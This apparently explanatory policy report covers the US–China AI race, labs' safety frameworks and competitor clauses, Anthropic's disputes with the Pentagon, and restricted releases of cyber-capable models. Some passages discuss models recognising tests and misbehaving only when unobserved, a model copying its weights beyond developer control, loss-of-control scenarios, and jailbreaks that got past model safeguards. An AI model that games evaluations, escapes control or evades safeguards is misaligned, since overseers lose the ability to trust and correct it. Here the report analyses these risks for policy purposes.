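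It is also hard to picture the United States or China risking nuclear war over a data centre. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes this point but adds that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore more convincing as a warning against a secret crash programme than as a policy that two governments could rely on for years.

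### How talk of a race could create one

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that calling AI a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. They said the label makes careful discussion look like a delay and encourages other countries to start racing. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project with shared benefits.

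Law professors Arbel and Tokson describe how an AI race could escalate through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One country speeds up because it thinks it is in a race. The other can't tell whether the purpose is defence or domination, so it speeds up too, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right. In the United States, politicians in both parties commonly describe AI as a race. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, said that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

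In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and argued that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* largely agrees. China's public statements do not suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States has allowed sales of some advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and would benefit from lighter rules.

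Public statements are weak evidence about secret plans. If China had a programme to build superintelligence, outsiders might not be able to tell until quite late.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that the race is not worth running, because there is no point at which one side has won and knowledge spreads. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but attribute this to factories and practical know-how that are harder to copy than software. They also think the economic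 benefit of leading is smaller than politicians assume, since customers can easily switch between models.

The main exception would be an AI that could improve itself, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, since most technologies bring diminishing returns and AI also needs chips and electricity. They were writing in May 2026, and their doubt became harder to hold that November, when the AI Security Institute told Burnham that the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Its *Technical primer*, published the same day, still lists the speed of this process as uncertain and says that progress could slow down.

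### The Manhattan Trap

Unlike Arbel and Tokson, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume in *The Manhattan Trap*, written in late 2024, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other country, and that governments understand this. They argue that these same assumptions make a race self-defeating, for reasons to do with war, control and democracy.

A rival that understood the stakes might attack before the leader finished building its AI. An AI powerful enough to defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they had failed to align it, which is more likely if they were in a hurry. Even if the leader avoided a war and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's courts, voters and legislature, so an American victory might destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

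Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does. In the earlier example of two companies, fining a company that was careless while the other was careful turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. For governments, the risk of war or loss of control replaces the fine. With the same numbers, a country should hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

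The argument is strongest against people who hold the extreme view of AI's power. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage can avoid the trap, because that advantage is still worth having and a rival has less reason to start a war over it. The White House plan mostly reflects this more moderate view. It says that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set standards and gain economic and military benefits, a claim more about markets and influence than about superintelligence.

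Fear can also keep a race going when both sides see the danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was losing to a rival. Being careful alone was worth 0 in the two-company example, but a frightened government may value holding back alone at far less. If it values that outcome at −8, it should hold back only when it is more than 90% sure the other side will too. Few governments will be that confident through trust alone, so Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation depends heavily on verification.

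### What the governments say and fund

The usual reply to critics of race language is that the United States and China were rivals in AI before anyone objected to the word "race". Both governments also have programmes that a change in vocabulary would not end. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 and a smaller AI fund in 2025. The United States set aside $39 billion in 2022 to subsidise chip factories, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

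But they are consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which is about a race to superintelligence. Two countries can compete hard over chips, exports and military software without either one committing everything to building superintelligence first. Most of this spending would make sense even if superintelligence were impossible.

Governments require safety tests for drugs and cars even when companies are competing, because a few months' delay doesn't decide anything permanently. The case for dropping such requirements in AI rests on the belief that a delay there might have permanent consequences. Arbel and Tokson suspect that for some companies the race is "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. If so, those companies would have found another excuse without China, and better relations between the US and China would improve testing less than one might hope.

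Britain's experience suggests that a government can talk about AI in terms of security without calling it a race. The British government is competing too. In June 2026 a minister put its investment in British AI companies and hardware at £1.6 billion, more than ten times the extra money the institute received that autumn. But it also treated testing as part of national defence and paid for more of it, including research on models that might escape control. Britain's only company near the frontier is Google DeepMind, which an American firm owns, so the country loses little by being careful. The United States has much more to lose from slowing its companies down, which may explain the difference between the two countries better than the words either government chose.

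## Labs make their safety promises depend on rivals, April 2025 to March 2026

Safety frameworks are voluntary, so the companies that write them can change them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each included a passage in their frameworks about what they might do if other developers were less careful. These competitor clauses are useful evidence of how rivalry affects safety because the companies wrote and published them themselves.

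### What the competitor clauses allow

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, quotes all three clauses as they stood in 2025.

| Company | What would trigger the clause | What the company might do | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (October 2024) | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards | Admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate |
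| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Not adopt its own protocols | None in that passage |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

OpenAI's clause attracted the most criticism. Fortune (2025) reported objections to it alongside complaints that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation optional. But Anthropic had a competitor clause first. Its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the company broadened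 this exception in the policy's second version.

Google DeepMind's written policy has moved the other way. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". By September the company had removed that warning from the passage, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026 kept the newer wording. The company still makes the argument behind the warning there, that its protections will work for society only if all the relevant developers provide similar ones.

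All three companies rely on marginal risk, which is the extra risk one developer adds to what others have already created. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 2% chance each year that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe. A second company might calculate that relaxing its own safeguards would add only 0.2 percentage points. If ten companies relax their safeguards for this reason, the total risk doubles to 4%, even though each company was right about its own share.

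OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rival, so the rival's safeguards set the minimum for its own. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and a competitor released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4, this condition would let OpenAI drop to 5. The condition on overall risk might still prevent that, depending on what increase OpenAI considered "meaningful".

A company also has to find out what its rivals are doing. Anyone can probe the safeguards on a released model by trying to jailbreak it. Security is much harder to check, and AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't easily demonstrate its security level even if it wants to. Each developer therefore has some reason to suspect that the others are cutting corners.

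### Anthropic stops promising to hold back alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate protections. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build those protections in time, whatever its competitors did. The new version dropped that commitment.

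The reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told TIME, which broke the story in "Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge", that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

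Rivalry was only part of Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and cited RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 security was not yet possible.

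Williams and Freund describe another weakness in the old promise. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have committed it to very expensive protections or even a pause. When the tests are ambiguous, that incentive could easily affect the result.

### What the new policy still requires

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, it will keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a risk report every three to six months, and set and publish safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Security at about SL4, which should stop standard operations by leading state hacking groups, has moved to its recommendations for the industry.

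Those recommendations link security to cooperation, because the protection a developer needs depends on which capable attackers remain outside an enforceable safety agreement. Developers bound by such an agreement would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If that is right, a safety agreement would also make security cheaper.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In February it defined such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

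- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match their level of protection and delay until it does.

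It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any competitor's protection that is clearly better and no more expensive, but it does not promise to delay while doing so.

The promise to delay when in the lead resembles the 2016 race model, in which the leader gives up some of its lead for safety. But neither promise of delay applies to a close race with a careless competitor, where the pressure to cut corners is likely to be strongest. The condition that every competitor be careful is also hard to meet. If each of four rivals had an independent 80% chance of showing that its model was safe, there would be only a 41% chance that all four did.

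By July, Anthropic had clarified in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when neither commitment applied. The training delay it announced that November suggests it meant this, although the policy did not require it to pause in a close race.

### How METR and GovAI's researchers responded

Chris Painter, METR's director, welcomed the new policy's risk reports and public goals in comments to TIME, which Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* repeats. But Painter took the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because capabilities were advancing faster than ways of assessing and reducing the risk. Painter also warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a fixed line could accept one small increase in risk after another and never reach a point where it had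 to stop.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the competitor clause had always allowed it not to. They thought it better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still worried, mainly that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

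They also point out a change that seems more important than the wording about pauses. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors were lax. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. Companies can see so little of each other's security that Anthropic will often not know what its rivals are doing. In those cases, the old policy favoured keeping the stronger protections, while the new one favours doing without them.

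### Evidence that competition cut safety work

A company can change its promises without changing what it does. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection in February 2026. The evidence that competition reduced actual safety work is more limited than the evidence that it changed promises, and comes mostly from the press.

The best-known claim, from an April 2025 Financial Times report, is that OpenAI cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A May 2025 forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, repeats it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its reviews since GPT-4. These are probably not independent confirmations, since later articles often rely on the same original report. The Financial Times had to rely on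 accounts from people involved, because OpenAI doesn't publish records that would let outsiders compare testing times.

Part of the change may be due to automation rather than competition. OpenAI's revised framework relies more on automated tests, which take less time, and uses in-depth reviews to check them. But this would not explain why outside testers also got only days, as the Financial Times reported. Testing periods probably became shorter, though the evidence comes mainly from one newspaper's sources. It is less clear how much quality suffered, or how much of the change was due to competitors.

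Late safety documents are easier to verify because anyone can compare the dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published one some weeks later. The delay is strong evidence that Google was willing to release a leading model before outsiders could read about its risks, but weak evidence that testing was unfinished at release, because Google could have completed the tests and been slow to write them up.

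None of these sources shows what a company would have done with less competition. The competitor clauses come closest, because companies name their rivals' behaviour there as a reason for doing less on safety. The clauses are strong evidence of what companies are prepared to do, but they don't show that a company has lowered a safeguard because of a rival.

### Anthropic's security standard and the exception for insiders

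Anthropic's stricter protections of May 2025, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, are the best example of a framework leading to more safety work. The company says its policy led it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous biological and chemical content, and that some other companies have since added similar ones. The policy made the protections a condition of release, so staff had to build them to sell the model.

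But Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before having to meet it. The standard was meant to protect model weights against most attackers, and it originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

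Anthropic said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. It also thought the relatively few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to the risk.

That explanation is only partly convincing. A single employee can steal a model, and if the thief posts the weights online, many people will have an unguarded copy. LLaMA's weights had already leaked this way in 2023. AI Lab Watch also points out that an outside hacker can often take over an employee's account, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026, and then has the same access as the employee.

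AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence. If so, Anthropic's alternatives were to delay its new model or break its own policy, and a delay would have been easier with less competition. Customers still got a model with stronger safeguards and better-protected weights than Anthropic's earlier ones. The framework seems to have produced this improvement, although Anthropic removed the last and hardest part of the security standard.

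### How safety frameworks spread

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and 11 other companies had one by early 2026. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look more responsible. The ideas also reached lawmakers, and California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

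It is hard to tell how much of this was due to competition. A company might publish a framework to please customers, but it might also want to meet governments' expectations or avoid stricter rules. Some companies also promise much less than others. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, only eight included conditions for halting development.

The competitor clauses spread in much the same way. Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024, and similar wording appeared at Google DeepMind in February 2025 and at OpenAI in April. Each company may have reached the idea independently, because the problem is obvious. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's protections do much less good if the rest of the field lacks them. But if companies copy each other's good practices, they probably copy the exceptions too.

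In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran their own alignment tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while some other OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse. No regulator forced the companies to do this, so it is evidence that direct competitors can cooperate on safety. But neither company had to concede much. The models were already on sale, so the tests didn't delay any releases, and neither company had to reveal how it trained its models.

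### Does competition make models better aligned?

Will Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a stronger claim for competition. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), he argues that pressure to release new models has given companies a powerful reason to build better alignment tools. His main evidence is Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic. One AI model holds realistic conversations with another to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse, and a separate model then scores the conversations.

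Misalignment scores on these audits fell sharply during 2025, even as the models became more capable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all improved. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said of the auditing models that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". He meant researchers could make a change, measure the result and keep what worked.

Rinehart connects this with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's view that nobody knows in advance what will make a technology safe. People have to build things, find the faults and correct them, and each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, slowing down also slows the search for safety. The argument works well for faults that show up early and do limited damage, such as a chatbot that flatters its users, but less well for faults that nobody can correct afterwards. For example, if a model copies its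 weights to a server outside its developer's control, the developer may learn a great deal but be unable to get the weights back.

Commercial pressure is a plausible reason for the improvement, since a business doesn't want an AI agent that deceives its staff. But xAI faced the same competition and, as Rinehart acknowledges, was "a different story altogether", so competition alone was not enough. The improvement could also have come from researchers who cared about alignment for its own sake, or from a better tool. Separating these causes would require knowing how much alignment work the companies would have done with fewer rivals, which the audit scores don't measure.

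The models may also have improved less than the scores suggest. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of difficult situations when it thinks they are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the tests, auditors will see it misbehave 8% of the time. If a later model recognises 80% of the tests, auditors will see it misbehave 2% of the time. The score has fallen by three-quarters, although the two models would behave identically in real use.

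Nobody has shown that this explains the whole fall in 2025, and it probably doesn't. Companies also changed how they trained their models, and some of those changes should have helped outside the tests too. But in its February 2026 policy, Anthropic declined to guarantee that it could keep the risk of sabotage low, because models might become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". A score also becomes less reliable when researchers use it as a target, because they tend to keep changes that raise the score whether or not those changes improve the model.

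Auditors could test the explanation by comparing scores on scenarios that a model seems to recognise with scores on those it doesn't, or by checking whether misbehaviour in ordinary use fell at the same time. If misbehaviour fell equally in both kinds of scenario and in ordinary use, Rinehart's reading would be much stronger. Rinehart says there is no guarantee that the trend will continue in much more capable models.

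### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also penalize a company for keeping a safety restriction. Anthropic had worked closely with the US military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

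The dispute escalated quickly, according to a chronology that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes from the later court opinion:

- In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts.
- On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept.
- On 26 February, Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk.
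- On 6 March, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic's new safety policy took effect on the day of the meeting. There is little reason to think that one caused the other, although Engadget linked them. The Pentagon wanted to change the contract terms on weapons and surveillance, which the safety policy does not cover, and Anthropic refused two days after the meeting.

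The Pentagon argued that the restrictions were unnecessary because the law and military policy already dealt with both uses. It was also concerned that a commander can't plan an operation around software that might refuse to carry out part of it. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The same report described the designation as almost unprecedented for an American company, since the government normally uses it against opponents such as China.

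In the earlier example of two competing companies, a fine for carelessness made it easier for both to be careful. The Pentagon's decision had roughly the opposite effect, because Anthropic lost business by keeping a restriction while competitors that accepted the Pentagon's terms did not. But the loss was limited. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so most customers were unaffected.

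The dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, so it is not evidence that the government reduced testing or alignment research. It could still affect them indirectly, because a company that has lost a large customer over two restrictions may be slower to add a safeguard that the same customer would dislike.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the designations, ruling that it was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which was hard to reconcile with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

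On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that the restrictions on Claude and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The two rulings concern different laws, so both remain in effect.

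Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

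## Limits on who may use the strongest models, April to July 2026

About a month after the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk, Anthropic chose to restrict access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model, announced on 7 April 2026, could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use those flaws to break into systems. Anthropic feared that a general release would set off a wave of attacks, so it gave the model only to selected organisations. The scheme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix their software before criminals had anything similar.

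In June the US government imposed a restriction of its own on two later Anthropic models, and lifted it after 18 days.

### Who got Mythos Preview, and who didn't

The model's skill at security work came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for security. One of the flaws the model found, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

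There is outside evidence that the advance was real. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the software industry needed time to prepare.

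Most of the first partners were very large organizations. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them, and every partner it names is American. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model, which is different from using it to search a country's own systems for flaws. In late May Anthropic was still saying it would work with allied governments on the next expansion.

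That expansion came on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. The new group included power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It makes sense to start with such organisations, but the approach leaves out most small security firms and independent researchers. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools, and its roughly 200 partners made up at most one in a thousand of these.

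While Anthropic withheld the whole of Mythos, OpenAI sold a safeguarded version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and withheld only a less restricted one. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, checks who users are and gives verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 that is more useful for security work, but still restricts requests that could enable real harm. Another version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, refuses far fewer requests, and only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure can use it. According to The Decoder, it performs about as well as Mythos in tests of cyberattacks, which means the two companies reached a similar level within weeks of each other.

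### Finding flaws was faster than fixing them

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 400 in its most important systems. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

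Outsiders could check little of this at first. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the initial agreements bound partners to confidentiality and that Anthropic did not let them publish their findings until May. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

It did give figures for open-source software, the free code that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects.

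| Open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, of those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical, of those checked | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, of those reported | 75 |

People confirmed about 62% of the checked flaws as high or critical. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws would be serious. If maintainers had produced all 75 patches in the six and a half weeks after the launch, their pace would be about 50 a month, and patching 3,900 flaws would take more than six years.

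That projection is too gloomy, because many of the reports were new and maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged a bottleneck. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly.

Companies fixing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these flaws were, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 75. It still suggests that defenders may gain more from wide access to a good model and people with time to write patches than from narrow access to the best model.

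A patch also has to reach users, and the period before it does has become more dangerous. Open-source projects often publish a fix before they ship the update that contains it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Giving defenders a model early can therefore increase the risk to users for a while if defenders publish fixes faster than they deliver them.

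### How long a restriction on access lasts

Keeping a model from criminals only helps until they can get an equivalent elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If the same gap held for a model announced in April, defenders would have until October or November before an open-weight model matched it.

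AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had given a somewhat shorter estimate in July, putting the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the previous Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. No one was defending the simulated networks, so the results are better evidence about attacks on poorly protected targets than about attacks on well-protected ones.

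The usual gap may not predict how long open-weight models will take to match a model that jumped ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did. A gap of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. GLM-5.3 had therefore probably not caught up with Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. AISI likewise warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

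Anthropic's researchers thought the head start had already ended. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques, none of which worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a competitor's model is dangerous, but CAISI, the American testing centre, also assessed GLM-5.3 that month and rated it above other open-weight models for cyber ability. The two views are compatible if GLM-5.3 can carry out the same kinds of attack, but less reliably.

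On either view, defenders got between five months and perhaps a year. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* was premature when it argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made restrictions on Mythos pointless. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. A few months is enough time for a large company to fix hundreds of flaws in its own products, but not for volunteers to fix thousands.

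### Fable 5 goes on general sale

On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. On 2 June it wrote that it still had not developed them. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release".

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. They differ mainly in their safeguard classifiers. Fable 5's classifiers are set to block clearly harmful requests, requests that could be either harmful or defensive (such as finding flaws in a program), and a further margin of requests that are probably harmless. With a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much wider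 than for any earlier model. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, which it said hurt its standing with customers.

The change of position within a week looks abrupt. Competition may have contributed, since GPT-5.5 was already on sale and Anthropic had just filed confidentially to list its shares. But this does not show that Anthropic released the model too soon. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. American and British government testers and outside firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The wish to sell the model probably both shortened the wait and motivated better safeguards.

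### The voluntary review in the executive order of 2 June

A week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It asked officials to design a way for developers to show the government their strongest models before release. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text. The review works in three steps:

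1. A developer asks whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get it early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

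All of this is voluntary, and the order says nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. That help could reach some organisations that Glasswing left out.

The length of the review was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The government reviews a model before trusted partners get access, so a long review also delays defenders while competitors keep training. If a lead over open-weight models lasts six and a half months, a 14-day review uses up about 7% of it, a 30-day review about 15%, and a 90-day review almost half.

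Officials had 60 days to design the scheme, so it did not yet exist when the government first objected to a model.

### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could use one of them. The government learned of their report three days after the release.

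- On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.
- On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
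- On 30 June, the government lifted the order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

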